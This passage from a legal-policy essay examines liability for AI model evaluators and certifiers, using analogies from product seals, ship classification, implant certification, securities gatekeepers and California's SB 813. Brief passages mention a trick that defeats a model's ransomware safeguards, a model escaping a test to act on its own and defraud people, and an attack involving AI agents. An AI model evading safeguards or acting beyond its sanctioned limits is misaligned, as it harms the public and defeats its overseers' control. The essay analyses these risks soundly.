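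The ruling only allowed the case to go to trial. For the motion, the judge assumed that the laboratory had been negligent, which the laboratory denied. Some later courts have read the condition about risk more narrowly. In *Patentas v. United States* (1982), a case about Coast Guard safety duties on a tanker that exploded, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that a defendant increases a risk only by changing the situation for the worse. Under that reading, a laboratory that merely overlooks a flaw does not increase the risk. Hempstead would then have had to meet another condition, for example by proving that the manufacturer skipped its own tests because it trusted the laboratory's.

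Having relied on a certificate can help a victim sue the certifier. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), a woman slipped on her kitchen floor in shoes she had bought that day. The shoes carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, a magazine whose publisher, Hearst, charged for the seal's use. She alleged that she had bought them because of the seal and that Hearst had tested them carelessly or not at all. The California Court of Appeal let her sue for negligent misrepresentation because Hearst had used its reputation to help sell the shoes and so owed ordinary care to buyers who relied on the seal.

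Hearst argued that calling the shoes "good ones" was only an opinion. The court replied that someone who presents themselves as a disinterested expert can be liable for a careless opinion. That rule is harsher than the one in *Omnicare*, which usually protects sincere opinions in a share offering. An AI evaluator could not count on avoiding an injury claim by labeling its conclusions as opinions.

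The court refused to make Hearst strictly liable. Hearst had claimed at most to have examined samples, and the judges did not want to hold it liable for a manufacturing defect in a single pair of shoes. That reason would be weaker for AI, since every copy of a given model version is the same.

*Hanberry* has remained a narrow exception. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal described it as the only reported California decision to hold a publisher liable for a product it had advertised. *Hanberry* also requires physical injury. In a case described by the law firm Severson, a shopper complained that a certifier had falsely endorsed poultry as humanely raised. She could not use *Hanberry* because the label had not physically injured her.

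The victim does not always have to be the person who relied on the seal. Section 311 of the Restatement, which the *Hanberry* court quoted, also protects third persons if the speaker should expect that someone else's reliance will endanger them. If the buyer had fallen onto a child, the child might have had a claim even without having seen the magazine.

### Ship inspectors

Classification societies resemble AI evaluators more closely than magazines do. They inspect ships against their own technical rules, the shipowner pays them, and a shipwreck can harm people who have never heard of them. Insurers usually want a society's certificate before they cover a ship.

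In June 1984 the cruise ship *Sundancer* hit a rock off British Columbia and sank. About two weeks earlier the American Bureau of Shipping had certified it as sound, missing two holes in a wall between watertight compartments and the lack of valves in the waste-water pipes. The owner, which had paid $85,000 for the inspection, claimed $264 million. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, rejected the claim in *Sundance Cruises Corporation v. the American Bureau of Shipping* (1993).

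The judges thought that nobody could have meant so small a fee to cover so large a risk, and that the industry could not survive on such terms. They put the claim at seven hundred times the fee, but by their own figures it was about 3,100 times. They gave more weight to the owner's control of the ship and its repairs. They compared the owner to a driver who crashes and then sues the licensing office for giving him a licence. The Bureau had also issued some certificates on behalf of the Bahamas, where the ship was registered, and Bahamian law protected the Bureau from suits over those certificates if it had acted in good faith.

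A developer that sued its evaluator after a disaster would face the same arguments. Those arguments are weaker against an outsider, who never agreed to the fee and had no control over the model. The judges said explicitly that a suit by an injured third party who had relied on the certificate would be different.

One buyer did recover from a classification society, in the Fifth Circuit case *Otto Candies, L.L.C. v. Nippon Kaiji Kyokai Corporation* (2003). The Japanese society certified a used ferry as free of defects although it had many open and obvious ones, and the buyer spent $328,096 on repairs. The society knew who the buyer was and that the sale depended on its certificate, so the case met the conditions of section 552. But the court ruled out similar claims by sailors, passengers and cargo owners unless the society actually knew that the certificate was meant to guide them. It worried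 that broader liability would make societies avoid old and damaged ships, which most need inspection, and would make owners feel less responsible for safety.

Spain tried to recover for a much larger group of victims. The tanker *Prestige* broke up off the Spanish coast in November 2002 and spilled oil onto the country's beaches, six months after the American Bureau of Shipping had renewed its approval of the ship. A Bureau subsidiary had run computer analyses of two tankers built to nearly the same plans, but nobody passed the results to the surveyors who examined the *Prestige*. Spain also alleged that the Bureau had ignored a fax from the ship's captain about serious structural problems.

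In the Second Circuit's *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012), Spain conceded that classification societies should be exempt from ordinary negligence claims but argued that the Bureau had been reckless. The judges found too little evidence of recklessness to hold a trial, so they did not decide whether a society owes any duty to a coastal nation. After nine years in court, Spain had recovered nothing from the Bureau.

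### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women received the implants. EU law required an outside check before PIP could sell them, so PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, as its notified body. TÜV examined PIP's documents and quality procedures and visited the factory by appointment. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that his staff had hidden the evidence before these visits. A French court convicted him of fraud in 2013.

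Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV should have made unannounced visits, and that checking the delivery notes and invoices for PIP's purchases would have exposed the fraud. The judge in *BarChris* had expected an underwriter's lawyers to make this kind of check.

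In February 2017, the EU court answered questions from Germany's highest civil court about medical device law. It held that notified bodies, which certify devices, had no general duty to visit unannounced, examine devices or read business records, but had to act if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court also held that their work was meant to protect patients. It left each country to decide whether patients could claim damages, as long as national law treated such claims no worse than similar domestic ones and did not make them practically impossible.

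The German court then rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, holding that TÜV was entitled to rely on PIP's documents and had done what the rules required. French courts applied the general rule that anyone whose fault causes damage must compensate for it. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018. In 2021 the Paris appeal court found that TÜV had been negligent. As Langenbucher puts it, TÜV was exonerated in Germany and held liable in France for the same conduct under the same EU directive.

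The contrast should concern anyone drafting a certification law, because TÜV could in effect use the directive's short list of duties as a defence in Germany, much as employers could use New York City's definition of a hiring tool. EU law now requires unannounced visits to makers of medical devices, so a certifier that omitted them today would be easier to sue. German law has also become somewhat more favourable to patients. In 2020 the same court held that patients have no contractual claim against a notified body but may have one in tort, depending on the facts.

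### Insurance under the EU AI Act

Article 31(9) of the EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to take out appropriate liability insurance for their assessments. Liability insurance pays only when the insured is legally liable, and the Act gives injured people no claim for damages. The insurance would therefore compensate a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system only if national law gave her a claim against the body that certified it.

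Langenbucher notes that the Act does not specify whether the insurance must cover claims by outsiders or only claims by the supplier that hired the notified body. She thinks it more likely that only the supplier's claims must be covered. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and suppliers of AI systems as manufacturers, but it does not cover certifiers because they are not manufacturers. A separate proposal on fault-based claims over AI would have covered some claims that the directive does not, but the European Commission withdrew it in October 2025.

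Victims might be able to sue the state if a public body issued the certificate. Germany treats TÜV's routine car inspections as a public function, so claims over them go against the state, but it treats TÜV's product certification as private work. Langenbucher considers state liability rarely available in practice. A European victim's chances against an AI certifier will therefore depend on which country's law applies.

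### A hospital attacked with a certified model

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $200,000 to test whether its model's safeguards stop people from creating ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The evaluator certifies that they do, but it carelessly tested an outdated version, and a well-known trick defeats the current one. A criminal who is never caught uses the trick and locks the computers of an American hospital for ten days. The hospital loses $12 million in income and spends $3 million restoring its systems. An ambulance has to take a heart patient to a hospital 40 minutes further away, and he dies.

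The hospital's claim for lost income would probably fail on duty. The evaluator did not know that this hospital would be harmed, and the hospital never received the certificate, so *Ultramares* and section 552 are both obstacles. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognize a duty for some economic injuries when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer, but his proposal concerns developers, and a court would have to extend it to an evaluator. The outcome for the $3 million is less certain because section 324A covers physical harm to property, and courts disagree about whether locked data qualifies.

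The patient's family has a stronger argument. The evaluator should have recognized that tests of ransomware safeguards protect strangers, including people who depend on a hospital. The evaluator could reply that the developer controlled the model and remained responsible for it. That argument defeated the *Sundancer*'s owner, who controlled the ship, but the patient had no control over the model.

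The patient had never heard of the certificate, so his family could not claim that he relied on it, as the buyer in *Hanberry* did. They could instead try to prove that the developer relied on it, for example with emails showing that managers released the model because the evaluator had approved it. That argument would fail if the managers had already decided to release it anyway. A law that forbade release without a certificate would make this much easier to prove, because the certificate would then have allowed the model onto the market, much as the listing did for Hempstead's extinguisher.

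Liability also depends on what the certificate says. In *Yanase v. Automobile Club of So. Cal* (1989), an attacker had shot dead a guest at a motel listed in an automobile club's guidebook. The California Court of Appeal rejected the suit because the club had made no claim in the guidebook about the safety of the neighbourhood. An evaluator that certified only a score on a particular test could make the same defence.

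To prove causation, the family would have to show that a careful evaluation would have found the weakness, that the developer would then have fixed it or held back the model, and that the criminal could not have done the same damage with another model. Suppose each link is 70 percent likely, given the ones before it. The chance that all three hold is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343,

or about 34 percent, while an American civil court normally requires more than 50. The evidence about the criminal would be especially poor, since nobody knows who he is or what other tools he had. He might have switched to a freely downloadable model the same afternoon.

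The evaluator would also argue that the criminal's deliberate act broke the chain of responsibility, but that argument is weak here. Under section 449 of the Restatement, a third person's act does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant negligent. The evaluator's job was to check whether criminals could misuse the model. If their crimes automatically excused the evaluator, nobody could hold it responsible for doing that job badly.

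The family's claim would therefore most probably fail on causation, especially if the certificate was voluntary. It would have a real chance only if the law required the certificate and investigators recovered the criminal's conversations with the model.

The hospital itself might have a stronger claim in France. French law has no general rule against recovering lost income, so the hospital would not face the obstacle that *Ultramares* creates. It would still have to prove that the evaluator's fault caused the attack, and it would lack the same evidence about the criminal.

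## Choosing between negligence, strict liability and capped liability

If a legislature gives the heart patient's family a right to sue the evaluator that certified the model, it must also decide what the family has to prove about the evaluator's work. Under negligence, the evaluator pays only if it was careless, and the statute can put the burden of proof on either side. Under strict liability, it pays if its certificate was false, however thoroughly it tested the model. The legislature can cap the amount under either rule.

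Section 11 applies a form of negligence to auditors and other named experts, who escape liability by proving that they investigated reasonably. American scholars have argued since 2001 about whether to abolish that defence. Their proposals were designed for underwriters and auditors but are specific enough to test on an AI certifier.

### Partnoy's percentage

In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), Frank Partnoy proposed that whenever an issuer paid damages for securities fraud, by judgment or settlement, each of its gatekeepers would pay a share, whether or not it had been careful. The gatekeeper and the issuer would agree on the share in advance and publish it. The law would set a minimum, such as the gatekeeper's fee or between 1 and 5 percent of the damages. Each gatekeeper would be liable only for its own part of the work, so a law firm would not pay for errors in the audited accounts.

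If an auditor had agreed to cover 10 percent of the issuer's liability and the issuer settled for $200 million, the auditor would owe $20 million, without a trial over whether it had checked enough invoices.

Partnoy objected to the due diligence defence mainly because of its cost. Gatekeepers do expensive work partly to have evidence for a later trial, and the trial itself is expensive because nobody knows in advance what a court will call reasonable. The SEC had adopted a rule listing factors for judges to consider, but Partnoy knew of no court that had dismissed a Section 11 claim because of it. He also thought some trials over a gatekeeper's care would achieve almost nothing. Managers at Aurora Foods, for example, allegedly fooled their auditors by disabling the accounting software and keeping a second set of books. Discovering that would have been very costly for any auditor.

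Kraakman argued that strict liability would deter gatekeepers too much and might make them give up the work. Partnoy replied that a gatekeeper could avoid this by negotiating a smaller share of the liability. Gatekeepers would then become more like insurers and less like police, and he compared the arrangement to reinsurance, in which insurers pass agreed percentages of a risk to other insurers.

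The proposal assumes that investors would notice the published share and prefer issuers whose gatekeepers had accepted a large one. It also assumes that gatekeepers would bear the damages themselves, but underwriters routinely make issuers promise to reimburse them, although the SEC disapproves. Partnoy conceded that if gatekeepers could insure all their risk, liability would no longer deter them.

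Partnoy's formula would need one change for AI, because it bases the gatekeeper's share on the cash the issuer actually paid. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion causes $500 billion of damage and pays out everything it has. A certifier with a 1 percent share would owe $1 billion, although 1 percent of the damage is $5 billion. The certifier's liability would stop growing once the developer ran out of money, which is when the victims would most need another source of compensation. A legislature could avoid this by basing the share on the damages the victims had proved.

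If the proposal were copied into an AI statute, it would also be milder than "strict liability" suggests. An issuer is liable for a false registration statement even if it was not at fault, but an injured outsider usually has to prove that an AI developer was negligent. The certifier would therefore pay only after the outsider had proved the developer's negligence, though she would not have to prove that the certifier was negligent too.

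### Coffee's multiple of revenue

In *Gatekeeper Failure and Reform* (2004), Coffee proposed a more limited form of strict liability. He too would make auditors and similar gatekeepers insurers of their clients' disclosures, but he would keep lawyers under a fault-based rule. He would cap a gatekeeper's liability at perhaps ten times the highest annual revenue it had recently earned from the client.

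Coffee doubted that private bargaining would produce a sensible percentage. Only four large audit firms remained, and he did not expect them to compete by accepting more liability than the law required. Managers might also prefer a gatekeeper with little at stake because they could more easily talk it into risky practices. He also feared bankruptcies, since a tenth of a $50 billion loss in a company's market value from accounting irregularities would be $5 billion.

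Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, answered that companies pay far less in settlements than their shareholders lose on paper. Securities class actions settled for an average of about $15 million to $25 million between 2000 and 2002, excluding Cendant's $3.5 billion settlement. He took the point about managers more seriously and gave it as the main reason for a legal minimum.

The two formulas would produce similar totals. The average audit fee in one survey of 1,240 companies was $1.3 million, so Coffee's cap would be about $13 million, close to the average settlement. The formulas' results would differ much more in individual cases. The table compares a 5 percent share with a cap of ten times revenue for a certifier that earns $2 million a year from a developer. It assumes that Coffee's insurance pays the whole loss up to the cap.

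| Damages | Partnoy, 5 percent share | Coffee, cap of 10 × $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.5 million | $10 million |
| $400 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $20 million |

Partnoy objected that Coffee's gatekeepers would take too much care over small frauds and too little over large ones. The table supports his objection. The liability of Coffee's certifier stops rising once damages pass $20 million, so it gives the certifier no reason to take more care over a model that could help cause a pandemic than over one that could disrupt a hospital for a week.

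But few certifiers could pay the $500 million in the last row. For a small evaluator, Coffee's cap is closer to what victims might actually receive.

British law already permits something like Coffee's formula, but only between an auditor and its client. Cowan's *In with the audit crowd* reports that since April 2008 the two have been able to agree on a fixed cap or one calculated from the fee. Such an agreement could not bind the patient's family, who have no contract with the evaluator. Only a statute could limit their claim, and it would do so without their consent, so a legislature should have a better reason for a cap than the evaluator's convenience.

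### When careful developers leave

Strict liability can drive away the clients who deserve a certificate, as *Gatekeeper Liability* (Assaf Hamdani, 2003) explains. A gatekeeper that must pay for its clients' misconduct will raise its fees to cover the expected cost. If each client paid for its own risk, the fee might deter dangerous clients. But, as Langenbucher summarizes the argument, a gatekeeper that can't tell honest clients from dishonest ones will charge them all for the average risk.

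Suppose ten developers seek certification, and one of them hides a hazard with an expected loss of 100. If the unit is a million dollars, this could be a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion accident. The certifier is strictly liable for the whole loss and competition keeps its fees down to its expected costs. Leaving aside the cost of testing, each developer pays

100 / 10 = 10.

Three careful developers would pay at most 8 for a certificate, so they leave. The hazard has not gone away, and the fee for those who remain rises to

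100 / 7 ≈ 14.3.

If a certificate is worth 30 to each of the other six careful developers, they stay and pay 14.3 each. If it is worth only 12, they leave too, and the certifier has to charge the last developer 100. The only certified model on the market would then be the dangerous one, or there would be none if that developer refused to pay.

Hamdani also recognized that strict liability might not have this effect. If all nine careful developers had valued the certificate at more than 10, none would have left, but they would still have subsidized the developer with the hazard.

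A better test changes these results. Suppose it catches the dangerous developer 80 percent of the time, never flags a careful one, and costs 3 per developer. The certifier refuses anyone who fails. The expected loss drops from 100 to 20, or 2 for each applicant, and the fee becomes

3 + 2 = 5.

The three careful developers who left at 10 would now stay. Real tests also flag careful developers by mistake, and the fee would not reflect what those mistakes cost them.

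A certifier that cannot find the hazard may still notice warning signs, such as a developer that is slow to hand over its incident logs. Suppose two of the ten developers show such signs, and there is an 80 percent chance that the dangerous one is among them. The certifier could charge each of those two 80 / 2 = 40 and each of the other eight 20 / 8 = 2.5. At least one careful developer would face a fee of 40 through bad luck, but most careful developers would pay much less than before.

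Partnoy thought gatekeepers could set fees in this way. He pointed to Ernst & Young, which received warnings about an accounting fraud at the hospital company HealthSouth nearly a year before it came to light. The audit partners could not confirm the fraud, but they had learned that this client was riskier than others. Partnoy added that Coffee's cap would discourage such pricing, because a certifier that raised a client's fee from 10 to 40 would raise its own maximum liability from 100 to 400.

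Under negligence, a certifier that ran the reasonable test would owe nothing for a hazard the test missed. Its fee would be 3 instead of 5, and fewer careful developers would leave. But victims would bear the remaining expected loss of 20 unless they could recover it from the developer. Strict liability makes all the developers pay for that loss through their fees.

Hamdani's problem is probably smaller for frontier developers than for most clients if the law requires a certificate. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue would not stop selling its models to avoid a $10 million fee, though it might well forgo a voluntary certificate at that price. The fee could be far higher if the certifier had to cover a larger disaster. A 1 percent chance of a trillion-dollar loss, spread over ten developers, is an expected loss of $1 billion each.

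### Liability beyond what a gatekeeper can pay

In Hamdani's example, the certifier can pay for the accident. In reality, what it expects to pay is

*p* × min(*L*, *A*),

where *p* is the chance of an accident, *L* is the loss for which it is liable, and *A* is everything it owns plus its insurance.

Suppose an evaluator has $50 million in assets and insurance, and an accident would cost the public $10 billion. An extra test costing $800,000 would reduce the chance of the accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The test would save the public an expected 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million. Under strict liability, it would save the evaluator only an expected 0.01 × $50 million = $500,000, so the evaluator has a financial reason to skip it. Increasing the evaluator's legal liability from $50 million to $10 billion would make no difference, because it would be bankrupt either way.

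Negligence can work better here. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that a party with limited assets may take proper care under negligence when it would not under strict liability. Suppose the court would hold the evaluator liable for an accident only if it had skipped the extra test. Skipping the test now exposes it to an expected cost of 0.02 × $50 million = $1 million. Running the test removes that cost, so spending $800,000 on it is worthwhile.

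This is a strong argument for keeping a due diligence defence for small evaluators, and it has received too little attention in the debate over AI. But the argument holds only if evaluators can predict which tests a court will expect.

A loss of $10 billion is plausible. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a destructive computer worm that spread from Ukraine in 2017, caused about that much damage. Known insurance for AI risks is small by comparison. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, began offering policies of up to $50 million (0.5 percent of NotPetya's damage) to businesses that use AI agents. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million (3 percent) for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower.

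Insurers may offer more cover as they gain experience, but the warning in Anthropic's prospectus, quoted by CBS News, gives little reason to expect that it will be enough.

A large accounting firm could pay more than a specialist evaluator. Deloitte's firms around the world reported combined revenue of about $70 billion for their 2025 financial year, so a $10 billion judgment would equal one-seventh of it. But much of this revenue goes on salaries and payments to partners, and the firms in different countries are legally separate, so a claimant who won against the American firm could not simply collect from the German one. None of these firms could pay for the hypothetical $50 billion attack on hospitals.

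Bankrupting a gatekeeper also harms others by leaving fewer gatekeepers. When Arthur Andersen collapsed, large companies had one fewer auditor to choose from. Losing a specialist AI evaluator could matter more, because there are so few and its staff might take jobs with the developers.

The European Commission used a similar argument in 2008, when it recommended that member states limit auditors' liability. The commissioner responsible said that unlimited liability combined with insufficient insurance was no longer tenable. The Accountant also reported an insurance executive's warning that a cap would not make cover cheaper and could make audit reports less credible. Both had a point, because a cap near what the gatekeeper can pay takes little from victims and may keep the gatekeeper in business, whereas a cap far below that level reduces compensation and deterrence with no benefit in return.

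Insurance does not solve the problem by itself. An evaluator whose insurer pays every claim has less reason to test carefully, unless the insurer checks its work or charges careless evaluators higher premiums. A legislature that required insurance could also require a deductible, so that evaluators pay the first part of each claim themselves.

### The rating agencies' refusal in 2010

The closest thing to an experiment came in July 2010, when Congress suddenly increased the liability of credit rating agencies. Since 1982, an SEC rule had let issuers include ratings in a registration statement without the agencies' consent as experts, so the agencies avoided Section 11 liability. The Dodd-Frank Act abolished that rule. An issuer that wanted to include a rating then needed the agency's written consent, and investors could sue the agency if the rating proved misleading.

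Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch refused to consent to the use of their ratings in offering documents. Most companies selling ordinary bonds could leave the rating out. Issuers of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from pools of loans such as car loans, could not, because investors usually insisted on a rating and the SEC required issuers to disclose any rating on which the sale depended. Public sales of these securities stalled.

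Ford's finance company asked the SEC for help. On 22 July, the day after President Obama signed the Act, the SEC's staff replied that for six months it would not recommend action against issuers that left the ratings out. In November the staff extended this indefinitely. Sales resumed, investors still got their ratings outside the registration statement, and the agencies escaped the new liability.

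This episode should worry supporters of the existing law as well as supporters of strict liability. Congress had not made the agencies strictly liable, and they would have had the same due diligence defence as auditors. They refused anyway, because Section 11 does not cap experts' liability and the value of the securities they rated was enormous compared with their fees.

Auditors accept the same uncapped liability. They have detailed standards that help them prove they were careful, and most of what they certify has already happened. A credit rating predicts whether a borrower will repay, so even a careful one can turn out to be wrong. An AI evaluator's report contains both facts about the past, such as a model's test score, and claims that are largely predictions, such as that the model's safeguards will stop criminals.

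The episode is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the agencies had a reason to bluff. There were only three large agencies, and each knew that a frozen market would put pressure on the SEC. If the staff had waited six months, one agency might have offered its consent for a higher fee.

The EU adopted a less severe rule. Langenbucher notes that amendments adopted in 2013 make rating agencies civilly liable for intentional or grossly negligent misconduct. The agencies kept rating European securities, which suggests that gatekeepers will accept some risk of liability to investors if they can avoid it by doing minimally competent work.

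Liability may also have made the agencies' work less useful. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Dodd-Frank Act in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015). They found that after the Act, the agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The Act changed several rules at once, and investors seldom managed to hold an agency liable, so the study cannot isolate the effect of Section 11. Still, an AI evaluator that feared a lawsuit could similarly add so many qualifications to its opinions that developers and officials stopped reading them.

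The order of events in 2010 is a warning to any legislature that wants to make certificates mandatory. If the legislature requires certificates and exposes evaluators to unlimited claims on the same day, every evaluator may decline the work. Officials would then have to choose between blocking every new model and waiving the requirement. The legislature would be safer announcing the liability rule first and requiring certificates only after several evaluators had agreed to work under it.

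### Whether strict liability suits AI gatekeepers

Langenbucher concludes that legislatures should not extend strict gatekeeper liability from finance to AI, partly because AI evaluators lack the settled rules that auditors apply. An evaluator may have to choose its own test, and strict liability would make it pay if a better test, invented a year later, showed its conclusion was wrong.

She also collects older objections to making auditors strictly liable. The public may expect auditors to find every error in the accounts, but auditors do not promise this in their contracts and their powers of investigation are too weak to achieve it. Managers have considerable discretion under accounting rules, so they can sometimes prevent a misstatement more cheaply than the auditor. And a gatekeeper that fears large claims may recommend precautions that cost more than they are worth.

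All of these objections are more serious for AI. The public tends to read too much into a certificate, and developers still control how much evaluators see. Developers also decide how to train the model and when to release it, so they can prevent most accidents at lower cost than evaluators can.

Even in finance, legislatures have avoided strict liability for auditors. After the payments company Wirecard collapsed in a 2020 accounting scandal, Germany raised the limits on the damages an auditor can owe its client and removed them for gross negligence, but it did not give investors a right to sue the auditor. The US Congress responded to the Enron and WorldCom scandals mainly by changing who supervises auditors and what other services they may sell to the companies they audit.

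Unsettled standards are also an argument for strict liability, however, because a court applying negligence would have to choose between rival experts. Partnoy wanted strict liability to spare courts such inquiries, since they would need to decide only whether the certificate was false.

Which side is right depends on how specific the certificate is. A court can determine whether trained testers got past the safeguards in fewer than 1 percent of attempts. But if the certificate only calls the safeguards "adequate", the court must first decide what that means, so strict liability would bring back the argument it was supposed to avoid.

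Strict liability has a further advantage when several gatekeepers work on the same model. Tuch argued in *Multiple Gatekeepers* (2010) that scholars had mostly imagined one gatekeeper per transaction, although real transactions have several. Suppose an evaluator tests a model's safeguards and an accounting firm checks that the developer keeps them switched on. Under negligence, each can blame the other after an accident. If each is strictly liable for a fixed share, they have less to argue about, though they may still disagree over whose work was wrong.

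Supporters of strict liability could answer Langenbucher by proposing a cap on liability, a requirement that every developer obtain a certificate, or a due diligence defence. A cap makes the evaluator's losses predictable and insurable but not fair, since an evaluator could still owe $20 million for failing to run a test that nobody had thought of. The evaluator would have to price that risk into its fee.

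Mandatory certification keeps careful developers from leaving, which answers much of Hamdani's objection. Combined with a legal right of access, it could also give evaluators the information they now lack. It does not settle the standards, and it may increase public trust in the certificate because people will assume that a legally required document means the model is safe.

A due diligence defence addresses the unfairness directly, but it also removes most of the difference between strict liability and negligence. A regulator could make the defence predictable by publishing a list of required tests and updating it often. A short or outdated list would protect careless certifiers, as the rules for breast implants protected TÜV in Germany. The list should therefore be a minimum, and an evaluator that saw a warning sign should have to show that it followed up.

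The statute should also make the evaluator prove that it took reasonable care, as Section 11 does. The evaluator has the test records, which the patient's family has never seen. Requiring the family to prove negligence would reward evaluators that kept poor records.

A legislature could apply different liability standards to different parts of a certificate. It could make evaluators strictly liable, up to a cap, for facts about their own work, such as which version they tested and how often the safeguards failed. Evaluators control these facts and can check them at little expense, so they would have less reason to refuse consent than the rating agencies had. For conclusions about whether the model is safe enough, evaluators could keep a due diligence defence. The law could set the cap at the amount of insurance it requires evaluators to carry and, as Germany does for auditors, remove the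 cap for gross negligence.

In the hospital case, the evaluator had certified a model's safeguards after testing an outdated version. If the certificate named the current version, it was false, and under this rule the family would not have to argue about what a reasonable evaluator would have done. They would still have to prove that the mistake led to the patient's death, the weakest part of their claim. A legislature could shift that burden to the evaluator by requiring courts to presume that a careful test would have stopped the release unless the evaluator proved otherwise.

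## Certification that protects the developer from lawsuits

A legislature can also use certification to reduce a developer's liability. If the developer submits to review by a private body, people injured by its models lose some or all of their right to sue it. The reviewer need not be liable to anyone.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes such a bargain in detail. Dean Ball also co-wrote the proposal to regulate frontier developers according to their spending. He wrote the framework while he was a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored a similar bill in California, though he says the views in it are his own.

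### Ball's framework

The framework works as follows:

1. A legislature authorizes a government commission to license private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. Each body publishes its own standards for safety and security.
3. A developer that wants protection chooses a body and applies for certification.
4. The body certifies the developer if it meets the standards, and audits it once a year.
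5. While the certificate lasts, nobody can sue the developer in tort over harm that others cause by misusing its models.
6. The body can withdraw the protection if the developer stops complying.
7. The commission audits the bodies from time to time, decides whether to renew their licences, and can revoke the licence of a body that was negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations.

Ball wants the commission to license several bodies, so that they compete on cost and try different methods. One might specialize in models that anyone can download, another in robotics. The commission would judge whether an applicant has the technical ability to do the work, but it would not have broad power to write rules. A developer that disliked all the licensed bodies could opt out of certification and rely on ordinary tort law.

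If the commission revokes a certifier's licence, all of its clients lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Ball intends this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier. A careful developer would have a reason to avoid a certifier known for approving careless developers, because a disaster at one of them could expose the careful developer to lawsuits too.

### What the protection leaves out

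The safe harbour covers only misuse by other people. Victims of a criminal who uses a certified model to write ransomware cannot sue the developer, but people defrauded by a model that escapes from a test and acts on its own can. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would not have been covered, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. Ball also leaves developers liable for accidents on their premises and bound by statutes on civil rights, consumer protection and the environment.

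A developer loses the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Gross negligence is an extreme lack of care, such as releasing a model after engineers report that its main safeguard does not work. This exception is fair to victims, but it means a safe harbour would not end litigation, because victims would allege gross negligence and courts would still have to examine what the developer knew and did.

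Ball also suggests two weaker versions. In one, the full protection applies only to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that, the developer gets less protection or none. If protection ended entirely at the threshold, victims who together lost $499 million could recover nothing from a merely careless developer, while victims who lost $501 million could sue for all of it. Both sides would then dispute the size of the loss. Ball recognizes part of this problem and says the statute would have to name a neutral party to estimate the damage before any lawsuit.

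In the other version, a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, but the victim can rebut this with evidence. Ball expects that some developers would not seek certification for such limited protection.

### How SB 813 changed

California's legislature considered both kinds of protection and enacted neither. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces the bill through its versions:

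| Version | Who approves certifiers | Effect of certification in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Nobody; the bill concerned occupational therapists' records | None |
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| After the April 2025 hearing | Attorney general | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | None |
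| June 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using a new commission's criteria | None |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant evidence |

The March 2025 version was considerably more generous to defendants than Ball's framework. It covered injuries caused by the model itself as well as by misuse, and it protected even grossly negligent defendants and companies that used a certified product. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that notices serious safety problems in the certified software of its self-driving cars but sends the cars out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued either the company or the developer.

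According to the same analysis, Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier. Fathom thought only a handful of organizations were qualified, including itself. Applicants would have audited their own independence from the industry, and the attorney general could not have changed their plans for certifying models.

Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption. A victim could have overcome it with "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption". This would probably have been a small obstacle, because a victim who sues for negligence already has to prove that the developer was careless and would normally have brought such evidence anyway. An expert's testimony that the developer had skipped a standard test might have been enough.

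By January 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) records that TechNet, a technology trade group, then objected that the bill "lacks clear incentives". But TechNet had opposed the earlier version, which offered almost complete immunity, arguing that California should use established standards bodies and that the bill gave industry too small a role. Its later objection is therefore weak evidence that developers would have joined the scheme in exchange for protection.

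In June, McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan rewrote SB 813 to work with AB 1405, her bill on registering auditors. A state commission would have written minimum standards for compliance and advanced standards for developers that wanted to exceed them, but the final version dropped the commission. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills on 9 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported the bills, while the Business Software Alliance warned that California was creating its own auditing regime before national and international standards were ready.

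### What the enacted law does

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organizations, auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one.

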